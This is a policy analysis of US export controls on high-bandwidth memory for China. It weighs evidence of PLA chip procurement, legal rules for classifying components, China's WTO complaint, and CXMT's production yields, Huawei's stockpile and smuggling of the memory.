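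Other requests are closer to the tasks for which HBM matters. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to run two Chinese language models for research on the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects. At 80 GB each, those chips would hold 1,280 GB of HBM in about 80 stacks. In July 2025, another buyer asked for a server with H20s, whose main advantage over rival chips was memory bandwidth. The server was to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could involve modelling weapons.

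None of these studies establishes how much the PLA uses the chips. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that WireScreen's records do not show whether restricted items reached the military. WireScreen wrote more confidently that the PLA "has been acquiring" them. Delivery is more likely after a contract award than after a request for bids, but a supplier can still fail to find the chips. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages after the controls took effect.

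### Why the records name processors and not memory

None of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick quote is for HBM, and WireScreen's announcement describes no request for it either. An army unit would have no use for a loose stack of HBM, because only a packaging company can connect it to a processor.

An H100 combines a logic die and HBM in one package, and no military buyer orders either part separately. The 58 H100 records are therefore evidence about both logic and memory.

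Even the processor is often hard to find in the records. Military units frequently wanted Nvidia accelerators inside servers from the Chinese brands Sugon or Inspur, so that the purchase would look domestic. In late 2022, one signals-intelligence unit included four Nvidia workstations in a building-construction contract, according to The Wire China. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found the same pattern at universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that buyers often hide the chips in large orders for many products.

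Renting computing time leaves even less of a trace. In July 2024, a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia V100s or A100s, both of which use HBM. The chips could stay in a civilian data centre while the military sent its work over a network.

Researchers looked for AI systems and accelerators, so they might have missed an order for memory alone. Some buyers gave technical specifications instead of a model name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. A minimum memory bandwidth in one of those specifications would be the most useful evidence, because it would show that a military buyer cared about the memory itself, but the published examples do not include one.

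### Commercial models in military use

Armed forces can also benefit from HBM they don't own, by adopting a model that a civilian company trained on chips with HBM.

Chinese procurement documents provide good evidence that the PLA wants to use AI for military tasks. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset themselves. They found requests for help with targeting, tracking submarines, controlling drones and generating deepfakes. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell which projects had worked.

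The study left most requests for semiconductors to a later paper, so it is not a fair test of whether the PLA asks for memory. The closest requests it covered were for data storage. One buyer wanted to store records of at least five million faces and five million vehicles, and projects to map the oceans needed both storage and computing power. The storage would normally use disks and flash, though the computing might well use HBM.

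In later documents, McFaul and Bresnick found requests for specific commercial models. In August 2025, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Another buyer wanted one for commanding a group of unmanned vehicles, and a unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent penetration". DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, which was typical at the time. According to Epoch AI research cited by The Wire China, over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

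The PLA also routinely buys AI other than language models from commercial firms. Firms that reported no state ownership won 764 of the AI-related PLA contracts examined in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, more than any other category of supplier.

The PLA adopts software that was produced on someone else's logic dies and HBM. If this counts as military use of an H100, it is hard to see why it would not also count as military use of the HBM inside it. Whether such indirect use justifies controlling the component is a separate question.

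### The Pentagon's list and the memory makers

The Pentagon has officially linked two Chinese memory makers to the PLA. Under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021, it must publish a list of "Chinese military companies" at least once a year until the end of 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026). The list covers companies that operate in the United States and have direct or indirect ties to the PLA, including through military-civil fusion. A company can qualify without making anything specifically for the military.

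The Pentagon listed the flash memory maker YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) in early 2024, as The Star's *US deems more Chinese tech companies 'military' and a national security risk* (2024) reported. It added CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, in January 2025. On 13 February 2026, it published a new list and withdrew it shortly afterwards without explanation, according to The Washington Times (2026). That version left out both companies. The Pentagon restored both in the final list in June, and The Jerusalem Post found no other difference between the two versions.

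The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* reports that the listing imposes no immediate sanctions on the 188 companies. But the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts directly with them since 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later.

CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August 2026 to get off its list of Chinese military companies. It denied any affiliation with the Chinese military and said it sells its DRAM "for civilian and commercial use, not for military use", according to *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment. CXMT has an interest in denying military ties, and a company that sells DRAM for phones and servers cannot know where every chip ends up.

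The listing is still weak evidence about HBM. It concerns the companies' ties, not the military value of a particular product, and YMTC mainly makes flash. Both companies also briefly disappeared from the list while a visit by President Trump to China was pending, so diplomacy may have affected it. And if the PLA does get memory from CXMT, it has a domestic supplier, which would make a foreign embargo less effective.

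### How much advanced computing do armed forces need?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading AI companies will also slow the PLA, because those companies develop the country's best models and the PLA is adopting them. The argument depends on the PLA needing the best models, or at least better ones than it can already get.

Many weapons do not use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, was using an Nvidia Jetson Orin to navigate and recognise targets. The Jetson Orin is a small computer module that anyone can buy for robots, and it uses the same type of low-power DRAM as phones. HBM would add cost to such a drone and drain its battery, with little benefit for a small model processing one camera feed.

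Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make a broader version of this objection in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that the amount of computing behind a model is a poor guide to its military capability, and that narrow models built for one military purpose do better at that task. Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems that generated targets in Gaza. Neither is a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind that needs so much computing to train. They think the data behind such systems deserves more attention than the hardware.

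The examples are strong evidence that an army can use AI with lethal effect without frontier hardware, but weaker evidence of what armies will want next. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves describe militaries adapting commercial foundation models, and the PLA's requests for DeepSeek came later. Unlike a drone, a system that reads thousands of intercepted messages or plans a campaign may have to serve many officers at once and keep long documents in its key-value cache, both of which take a lot of fast memory.

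Even so, some of the language models the PLA has asked for can run on modest hardware. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the larger model would take up 35 GB and fit on a single Nvidia L20 card, which has no HBM. The card could generate up to about 25 tokens per second for one user, several times faster than most people read. Sixteen H100s would let the laboratory serve many more users or adapt the models to its own data. A shortage of HBM would slow this work but not prevent it, and an embargo could not cut off access to models that anyone can already download.

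Nvidia goes further and denies that the PLA needs its chips. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Nvidia is not a neutral source, because it wants to sell in China, but McFaul and Bresnick give the claim some support. They found that many PLA documents require domestic technology. The objection is weaker against a control on HBM than against one on finished processors. Huawei's AI chips also use HBM, so a PLA that switches from Nvidia to Huawei still depends on it.

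Military purchases also appear very small compared with civilian ones. If each of the 474 computers in NUDT's cluster, the largest contract WireScreen documented, contains eight accelerators, the cluster has 3,792 chips. That is about 0.3% of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in early 2025. Those H20s would have contained about 125 million GB of HBM, about 22 times as much as El Capitan. Classified purchases and rented computing could make the military share several times larger, but nearly all HBM would still be in civilian data centres. A control on HBM for China therefore mostly affects civilian companies, and most of its effect on the PLA would have to come through the chips and models those companies supply.

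## Does a component take on the military relevance of the chip it goes into?

An army has no use for HBM on its own, so the military case for controlling it depends on the processor that uses it, the models that run on that processor, and what armed forces do with those models.

### The argument step by step

BIS gave most parts of this argument in its December 2024 rule, though not in a single chain. In order, they are:

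1. Advanced AI adds significantly to a country's military capability.
2. A country needs AI chips in large numbers to develop and use advanced AI.
3. Those chips need HBM.
4. The target country cannot readily replace the HBM it would otherwise import.
5. Withholding HBM therefore withholds military capability.

To support the claim about military capability, BIS would need evidence that forces with better AI do important tasks noticeably better. Purchase records show only what armies want, and armies sometimes buy things that don't work. The Act also requires the gain to be significant, so slightly faster document translation would not be enough.

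Testing the claim that advanced AI needs many chips requires comparing models that used different amounts of computing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that US chip controls assume that progress comes mainly from training ever larger models. Caputo doubted this in early 2025, because leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their biggest training runs and had turned to models that reason at length before answering. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) make a related criticism in *Whack-a-Chip*. They found that the Chinese company Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model, on H20 chips it could buy legally, and concluded that better software was eroding the advantage the United States had gained from its hardware limits.

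Both criticisms weaken the case for controlling arithmetic speed more than the case for controlling memory. Reasoning models write long answers, and memory bandwidth limits that kind of work. The H20 also has more HBM than a standard H100, and Gupta and colleagues call the amount of memory on a GPU the most significant limit on training large models. Tencent managed without the fastest arithmetic but still used plenty of HBM.

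Cremean raises the separate problem that AI offers cheap, widely available ways to improve unsophisticated weapons, so an army might gain a good deal from it without many advanced chips.

Engineers can test the claim that AI chips need HBM by measuring how much performance a chip loses with slower memory. The loss is large when a model generates text and small when it processes a long prompt.

The claim about replacement can be tested against production volumes, yields and imports, which currently favour BIS. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports that CXMT has started making HBM3E in limited quantities, but that only 20% to 30% of its output is usable, compared with roughly 70% at SK Hynix. Because yields usually improve with practice, the claim about replacement is the premise most likely to become false.

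Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a national shortage of chips need not leave the military short. Suppose a country's armed forces use 2% of its AI chips and an export control halves the total supply. The government can still give the armed forces as many chips as before, so they lose nothing directly. Civilian users go from 98% of the original supply to 48%.

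The control weakens the army only if the shortage leaves civilian companies with worse models or less computing to offer, and the army depends on what those companies produce. The case for the control therefore requires that a country's AI industry as a whole, including the models it makes for office workers and students, adds significantly to military capability. This is the weakest premise because, although there is good evidence that the PLA wants commercial models, no one has publicly measured how much stronger they make it.

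### Why necessity is not enough

AI chips also need electricity, cooling equipment and copper. If a government could control anything that AI chips cannot work without, it could control all three. Caputo treats both energy and computing power as scarce resources for training large models. The United States does list portable electric generators for export control, but only for anti-terrorism reasons, according to *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the entry.

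The trouble is that an input can be indispensable and yet make no difference at the margin. Suppose each AI chip needs one logic die, eight stacks of HBM and a fixed amount of power. If a country has *L* dies, *H* stacks and enough electricity to run *E* chips, the number of working chips it can have is

chips = min(*L*, *H* ÷ 8, *E*)

Suppose each chip needs one die and eight stacks of HBM. With 1 million dies, 4 million stacks and electricity for 10 million chips, the country can have 500,000 working chips. Another 800,000 stacks would give it 100,000 more, while extra dies or another power station would give it none. All three inputs are necessary, but only more HBM would increase the number of working chips, because HBM is the scarcest relative to what each chip needs. If the country had 10 million stacks instead, dies would be the scarcest input, and only more dies would increase the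 number.

Real designers have more freedom than the formula allows, since they can put fewer stacks on each chip and accept lower performance. But the formula still shows that evidence about which input is scarce would help. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) describes a report that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM for its AI chips. If the report is right, Huawei has processors but not enough memory for them, and HBM is the scarce input for at least some of its production.

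### Four limits

If necessity is too weak a test, something else has to separate HBM from copper. Four limits look promising.

Export controls do less harm to other users when a component is specific, meaning that most demand for it comes from the use the government wants to restrict. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI has no distinct hardware, so governments cannot restrict its components without also impeding ordinary computing. This is true of most of the components in a data centre. HBM is closer to an exception than most, because phones and laptops do not use it and BIS could set a threshold that excludes their memory. But some networking chips, scientific computers and consumer electronics also contain HBM.

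If the target country can make the component or buy it elsewhere, a control mainly hurts the seller. When Japan tightened controls in 2019 on chemicals that South Korean firms needed to make chips, the firms could work around the controls. A study cited in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) found that trade in the affected chemicals between the two countries fell drastically, but both countries traded more with the United States. South Korea also exported more chipmaking equipment to China, which suggests that some Korean firms moved production to where they could get the chemicals more easily.

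The component's marginal contribution also matters, meaning how much withholding it affects the finished system after the buyer has adapted as well as it can. This limit is the closest to the Act's phrase "significant contribution" and the hardest to estimate.

Finally, the component must cross borders on its own, in a form an exporter can identify. SRAM is at least as necessary to an AI chip as HBM, but it is built into the logic die, so a government can't restrict it without restricting the whole die.

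The table applies these limits to exports to China. Server processors are the CPUs that run alongside AI chips, and power transformers are the electrical devices that change the voltage of the grid's supply. The judgements about both are rough.

| Item | Specific to AI and supercomputers? | Hard for China to replace? | Loss to AI if withheld | Sold on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | mostly | yes, for now | large for writing text, small for reading prompts | yes, until packaging |
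| Ordinary DRAM | no | partly | small, given Chinese supply | yes |
| NAND flash | no | no | small | yes |
| Server processors | no | partly | modest | yes |
| Power transformers | no | no | almost none | yes |

HBM is the only item that does reasonably well on all four criteria. Ordinary DRAM and flash fail on specificity, and Chinese companies already make both in quantity. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that CXMT and YMTC are booming, but that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. A data centre can't run without electrical transformers, but China makes its own, so an American ban would achieve very little.

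A worldwide ban on selling DRAM to China might hold back its data centres, but it would also hit makers of phones, cars and washing machines, which also use DRAM. A ban on selling electrical transformers would cost the seller money without achieving its purpose, because China could get substitutes.

HBM's position could also change if CXMT improves its yields or Chinese designers find another kind of memory that can replace HBM. *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that CXMT is turning to custom three-dimensional DRAM as a substitute, though it is too early to know how well that will work.

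### How export rules treat components

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally classifies an installed component as part of the product that contains it. BIS says a ball bearing inside a machine "loses its identity as a bearing", so the exporter needs to check only whether the machine requires a licence. The same applies if the exporter ships the complete machine in pieces. BIS classifies a bearing sold alone by its own specifications.

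The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this approach to HBM when it left finished processors out of the HBM entry. But according to BIS guidance, a list entry for a machine generally does not control the machine's parts unless it mentions them. By default, then, US rules do not treat a part as important just because it goes into an important product.

The main exception is for components "specially designed" for a controlled product. The law firm Steptoe describes the definition as "catch and release". It catches a component if it is for use in or with the controlled product. It then releases the component if one of several exclusions applies, most often because a component with the same function and performance also goes into products that are not controlled.

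Another release covers small parts. In its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of nut plates, which are fasteners that hold a nut in place. Fasteners are not sensitive just because an aircraft needs them. *PGI 225.770-1 Definitions*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing guidance, makes a similar distinction for weapons. It defines a major component as one "without which the end item is inoperable", such as an airframe or a tank tread. Rivets and bolts count only as parts, although a tank also needs its bolts to work.

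If BIS had tried to control HBM as a component specially designed for advanced processors, the rule would have covered HBM at first but probably then released it from control. The H20, which was just under the limits for processors, contained HBM, as do some consumer products. A supplier could have cited those products to claim the release.

The definition also has a stricter part, which covers items with properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the government controls. The parallel rule for weapons, eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, uses the same phrase. HBM would probably not meet this part either, because paragraphs a and b of ECCN 3A090 measure a processor by its peak arithmetic performance. If Nvidia replaced the HBM on an H100 with graphics memory, the chip would get the same score, so HBM is not responsible for any of the performance those paragraphs measure.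 This result reflects BIS's choice of measure more than HBM's importance to the chip, but it explains why BIS had to give HBM its own entry.

Under the de minimis rule, which considers how much of a foreign product's value comes from controlled American parts, a part can instead bring the whole product under US jurisdiction. If a foreign AI chip sells for $10,000 and contains $3,000 of American-made HBM that would need a licence for China, the controlled share is 30%. That is above the usual 25% limit, so the whole chip becomes subject to US rules when it goes to China. With $2,000 of such HBM, the share would be 20%, and the chip would not be subject to US rules under this rule. Because the calculation is based on value rather than function, a cheap part that the chip cannot work without might not bring it under US jurisdiction, while an expensive but replaceable one would.

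HBM is therefore treated unusually for a component, but there are precedents. BIS controls some bearings based on their precision and materials and leaves ordinary ones uncontrolled. Controlling all DRAM would be like controlling all bearings, because the rule would cover thousands of harmless products and officials would have to rely on buyers' promises to tell dangerous uses from harmless ones.

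### Where would the list stop?

Critics have worried for decades that this kind of reasoning could extend to almost any product. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls to the parties to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on trade in goods. An American official had defended the controls as limiting goods that would contribute "to the military potential" of the buyer, a phrase still in the Act today. Czechoslovakia replied that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential", according to Jaffe. The other governments rejected the complaint with little explanation.

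The rules on chips give the worry some support. AI models need AI chips, which need HBM, and making HBM requires machines to etch its vias. The Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted the chips, the HBM and the etching machines. It also requires a licence for any listed item that will help a Chinese company develop or make certain chipmaking equipment, including its components. This last rule covers items several steps further from a weapon than a processor is, and officials who had accepted each step found the next one reasonable.

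The best reply is that officials can stop at any step where a limit fails, and sometimes they do. In the same rule that restricted HBM, BIS moved some chipmaking machines to a new entry, ECCN 3B993, because they also had legitimate uses in making less advanced chips. It decided that these machines did not warrant a country-wide licence requirement or a presumption of denial, which is consistent with the specificity limit. BIS also left consumer DRAM alone. But it has not committed to any of the four limits, so exporters cannot know which link in the supply chain it will control next.

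### Is the real aim a technological lead?

China's government accepts that states may control exports for security reasons but denies that the United States is doing so here. After the December 2024 rules, its foreign ministry said that China "firmly opposes the U.S. overstretching the concept of national security". In its complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), China argues that the United States restricts civilian goods to weaken other countries' technological development and keep its own lead. China also notes that the US control list covers about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements.

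American documents offer China some help, since both the Act and the HBM rule mention American technological leadership alongside military concerns.

Ordinary protectionism is still a poor explanation, because the HBM control reduces sales to China by the American memory maker Micron, as well as by Samsung and SK Hynix. More plausibly, Washington wants to protect the lead of American AI companies, which benefit if Chinese competitors run short of chips. That motive is compatible with a military one, because under the strategic reading a lead in AI is valuable partly for its military uses. BIS's published reasons don't show whether it would keep the control if the commercial benefit disappeared.

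China has used this kind of reasoning too. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials "with potential military applications", and later eased some of its controls on minerals. A raw metal is even further from a weapon than a memory stack is. China has also drafted a rule requiring a licence to export a technique for bonding flash memory wafers together. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, reports that the draft classifies this technique under AI chip design and also covers DRAM technology, but not finished chips and drives. These measures don't justify the American control, but they make it harder for China to object in principle to controls on components and materials.

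### China's case at the WTO

China filed its WTO complaint, DS615, on 12 December 2022. Its commerce ministry said the American restrictions "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains", according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). China added to the complaint in September 2023 and again in January 2025, after the HBM rule.

Two of China's main claims concern the GATT. Article I requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any of them, and Article XI forbids most limits on exports other than duties and taxes. China argues that the United States breaks Article I by treating exports to China worse than exports elsewhere, and Article XI by refusing licences. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists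 China's other claims under WTO rules on services, investment and intellectual property.

The case has never gone to a panel of experts for a ruling. USTR answered that the controls concern national security and that the WTO is "not the appropriate forum" for such issues. A ruling might not settle the dispute anyway, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, so a losing side can leave a case unresolved by appealing.

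If a panel did hear the case, most of it would be about the security exception in GATT Article XXI. The exception allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations, two of which are relevant here. One is "war or other emergency in international relations". The other covers trade in arms, and trade in other goods if it is "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".

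The United States has long argued that each country may decide for itself whether the security exception applies. WTO panels have rejected this. In 2019, a panel ruling on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit held that a country has wide freedom to define its security interests but must act in good faith, and that the panel can check whether an emergency exists. In 2022, panels ruled against the United States on steel and aluminium duties and on labels for goods from Hong Kong because they found no emergency. In the Hong Kong case, the panel said an emergency required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states.

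Jaffe therefore thinks the United States would do better to argue that its controls concern supplies for a military establishment. No panel has ruled on how to interpret that part of the exception. Jaffe relies on a test from legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, which is based on how likely the item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and how widely used it is, and whether there is military tension. Under this test, ordinary commercial chips would not automatically qualify as military supplies. The United States would have to show that armed forces were likely to get them, and Jaffe thinks reports of the PLA buying Nvidia chips would probably be enough.

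Those reports would help less with HBM. A stack goes to a packaging company, then to a chip designer, then usually to a civilian data centre, and only a small part of the resulting computing serves the PLA. The United States would have to rely heavily on the word "indirectly". The phrase "military establishment" is also narrower than "military potential", as Czechoslovakia argued in 1949. A control that satisfies the Act because it weakens a rival's industry can still fall outside this part of the exception. Jaffe considers the overall case close, and the American position looks somewhat weaker for HBM alone than for processors.

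### Is the link to military power too loose?

The remaining objection is that commercial AI and military strength are too loosely connected to justify restricting chips or their components. Gupta and colleagues object that hardware limits apply regardless of what people will do with the models they train. Khlaaf and colleagues think data matters more than hardware and that governments should worry about the personal information inside commercial models, which can help armed forces choose targets and track people.

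However, Khlaaf and colleagues also give evidence that commercial AI is being offered for military work. Primer Technologies, an American company, advertised a system that writes targeting reports from public information, and another, Scale AI, pitched an "AI ammo-factory" to US special forces. These sales pitches don't prove that the systems work, but they show that companies expect to turn general-purpose models into military products with fairly little extra effort. If the same is true in China, there is a real link between its AI industry and its army, even if no one can say how strong it is. Concern about data is also compatible with controls on hardware, because a model needs both.

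An indirect link to military use is a weak reason to refuse HBM for a hospital's computer or a network switch, which has modest computing power and is many steps removed from military use. The link better justifies restricting sales of enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of AI processors, because that much computing power could affect which models a country can build. The presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers does not distinguish between these cases, and the exception for older HBM does so only in part.

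### Logic chips on the same premises

AI processors are mostly civilian goods too. Anyone who rejects the HBM control because most HBM goes to civilian data centres should also reject the processor control, because the processors go to the same data centres. The claims about military AI and the need for chips at scale also apply to both controls, as does the possibility that a government would give its army priority access to a reduced supply.

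The case for controlling processors is stronger in that it doesn't depend on the claim that AI chips need HBM. Military buyers also ask for processors by name.

HBM is harder for China to replace than processors are, which strengthens the case for controlling it. Chinese companies can use Huawei's processors instead of Nvidia's, even if they are slower, but those processors also need HBM, and Chinese makers cannot yet supply much of it. A foreign supplier could therefore add more to China's computing power by selling Huawei HBM than by selling it ordinary logic chips of the same value.

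The logic die is also a component. A bare H100 die has too little SRAM to hold a large model's weights, so it cannot run such a model by itself, and neither can a loose memory stack. If a stack has no military relevance because it cannot work alone, the same is true of the die. Both get their military relevance from the finished package, and the value of restricting either depends on which one the buyer is short of.

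## Can high-bandwidth memory be controlled in practice?

A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one unit of HBM3E in China at about $4,000 in November 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, according to Stan. By then the United States had restricted HBM sales to China for nearly two years. The price suggests that HBM still gets into China but buyers there cannot get nearly enough of it.

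HBM largely meets the Wassenaar criterion of foreign availability for now, because China makes very little of its own. The criterion of effective control is harder to meet, since Chinese companies bought millions of stacks before the rule took effect and smugglers have brought in more since.

### Chinese production through late 2026

The three leading makers of HBM are South Korean and American, so China is the only likely source outside the export controls. AI processors come from more designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but those designers mostly rely on one manufacturer, TSMC. Because both markets have few suppliers, controlling either product depends mainly on how much China can make itself.

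Forecasts about CXMT have been wrong in both directions. Observers expected it to mass-produce HBM2 in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that it had started about two years early. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that CXMT had run into trouble with HBM3 and postponed it to the second half of 2026. In February 2026, AI Frontiers reported that CXMT was still making HBM2 and had decided to skip HBM2E, the generation between HBM2 and HBM3.

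The first news of Chinese HBM3E came in August 2026, when The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was producing it in small quantities. Chinese chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory with their processors, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027, according to The Investor. None of the three companies has confirmed this publicly.

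Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported the first production figures on 28 October. Two people familiar with CXMT's plans put yields at 20% to 30% at CXMT and about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, so the small quantities reported in August were probably samples and trial runs.

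At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to start four units for each one it can sell. SK Hynix has to start about 1.4, so CXMT uses nearly three times as much silicon and factory time for each good unit. But fairly small improvements in each manufacturing step could change this quickly. For example, if every failure came from bonding the layers of a stack with eight bonds, raising the success rate of each bond from about 84% to about 96% would raise the total yield from 25% to 70%, nearly tripling the output of the same factory.

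CXMT's product is also less advanced than the name "HBM3E" suggests. In tests it performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3, one of the people told Reuters, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT has sent customers a second version meant to improve yields. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and both it and Samsung have moved on to HBM4. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Investor.

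China is about as far behind in logic chips as it is in HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's processors to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. But SMIC, China's leading logic manufacturer, already makes AI processors for Huawei in volume, while no Chinese company yet does the same for HBM.

Huawei ships HBM under its own name but has not said who makes it, according to *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026). When the company announced plans for "proprietary" HBM in September 2025, AI Frontiers thought that CXMT might make it, or that Huawei might make it with partners. Huawei's label is therefore weak evidence that the memory is made in China. According to the report that Stan describes, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship processor, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. If so, Huawei's domestic supply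 falls well short of its needs.

The most specific published estimate of Chinese output is also hard to interpret. In February 2026, AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese manufacturers could make about 7 million "dies", mostly HBM3, during the year, enough for about 600,000 processors comparable to Nvidia's H100. It assumed eight stacks per processor and that 70% of the packaged processors would work. The calculation comes out right only if "dies" means complete stacks:

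7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 processors

If the figure meant individual DRAM dies, with eight in each stack, the same supply would be enough for only about 77,000 processors. Even that number may have been too high for HBM3-class memory, because CXMT was only preparing for limited production in October.

This evidence supports the control on HBM3 and later generations, because China cannot yet replace them in quantity. The case is weaker for HBM2, which CXMT has been making for some time.

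### How much did Chinese companies buy in advance?

Chinese companies had plenty of time to stockpile HBM before US controls took effect. The US government signalled for nine months that restrictions were coming, according to AI Frontiers, and then gave companies about a month to comply after announcing the rule. Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups began buying more HBM from Samsung early in 2024. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, according to a source cited in The Manila Times' *Chinese firms stockpile Samsung HBM chips* (2024). Other buyers included satellite manufacturers and the internet company Tencent, according to Taipei Times (2024).

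Published figures for Huawei's stockpile include 6, 7, 11.4 and 13 million stacks, which mostly describe parts of the same total. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before the ban. The Decoder reports that 11.4 million of these came from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of them in the month before the restrictions took effect. That leaves 4.4 million that Samsung shipped earlier and 1.6 million from other sources.

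AI Frontiers divides the total differently, into the 7 million stacks from the last month and 6 million from before. It attributes both parts to Samsung, which does not fit the figure of 11.4 million, so the 6 million probably includes stacks from other suppliers. These accounts appear to rely on SemiAnalysis, so their agreement on 13 million is not independent confirmation. In August 2024, before the last-minute rush, Taipei Times reported that the size of the stockpile was already hard to estimate.

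It is also unclear how much of the stockpile belonged to Huawei. SemiAnalysis attributes all of it to Huawei, while The Decoder attributes it to China as a whole. Baidu and Tencent were buying too, so Huawei's share was probably less than 13 million.

If every package works, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis gives the same number. The table also shows the effect of the 70% packaging yield that AI Frontiers assumed for domestic production but apparently not for the stockpile.

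| Supply of HBM | Stacks | Processors, no losses | Processors, 70% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile before the ban | 13 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| AI Frontiers' estimate of Chinese output in 2026, read as stacks | 7 million | 880,000 | 610,000 |
| The same estimate, read as dies | 880,000 | 110,000 | 77,000 |

SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder, but it might have lasted longer. Huawei had enough logic capacity for 805,000 Ascend 910Cs a year, according to Design & Reuse's summary of SemiAnalysis's work, *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. That many chips would use 6.4 million stacks a year, so a full stockpile of 13 million would last about two years. The earlier date makes sense if Huawei had already used many of the stacks in 2024 or if other companies held a large share.

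At the same rate, the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in the last month would supply Huawei for more than a year. The delay before the rule took effect therefore harmed US interests, but it did not make the control useless, because each stockpiled stack can be used only once.

Advance buying weakened the controls on logic chips as well. Part of Huawei's capacity for 805,000 processors came from dies that TSMC had made before the United States cut off the supply. Stockpiling either component delays the shortage. But the stockpiled HBM will fall further behind the newest memory each year, and much of it may already have been old. In 2024 Huawei was using Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend processors, one source told the Taipei Times.

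### Smuggling

In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a technique that had begun to catch on among smugglers. They bring HBM into China packaged with processors of very little value, then recover the memory. This exploits BIS's decision to judge a co-packaged chip by its processor.

A similar trade had appeared in late 2024 and early 2025. SemiAnalysis reported at the time that restricted HBM was still reaching China inside chips that stayed under the limits on computing power. According to AI Frontiers, SemiAnalysis later judged that the trade had been contained, because the revenue of the companies involved had returned to normal. If the newer report is right, the trade has either started again or moved to other companies.

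No one has published a reliable estimate of how much memory gets past the controls. The Information relied on smugglers, Huawei customers and other people close to the supply chain, and said the full extent was unclear. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. SK Hynix added that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, although AI Frontiers lists the company as a lesser source of Huawei's stockpile. Both accounts could be true if Huawei got SK Hynix's memory through other companies.

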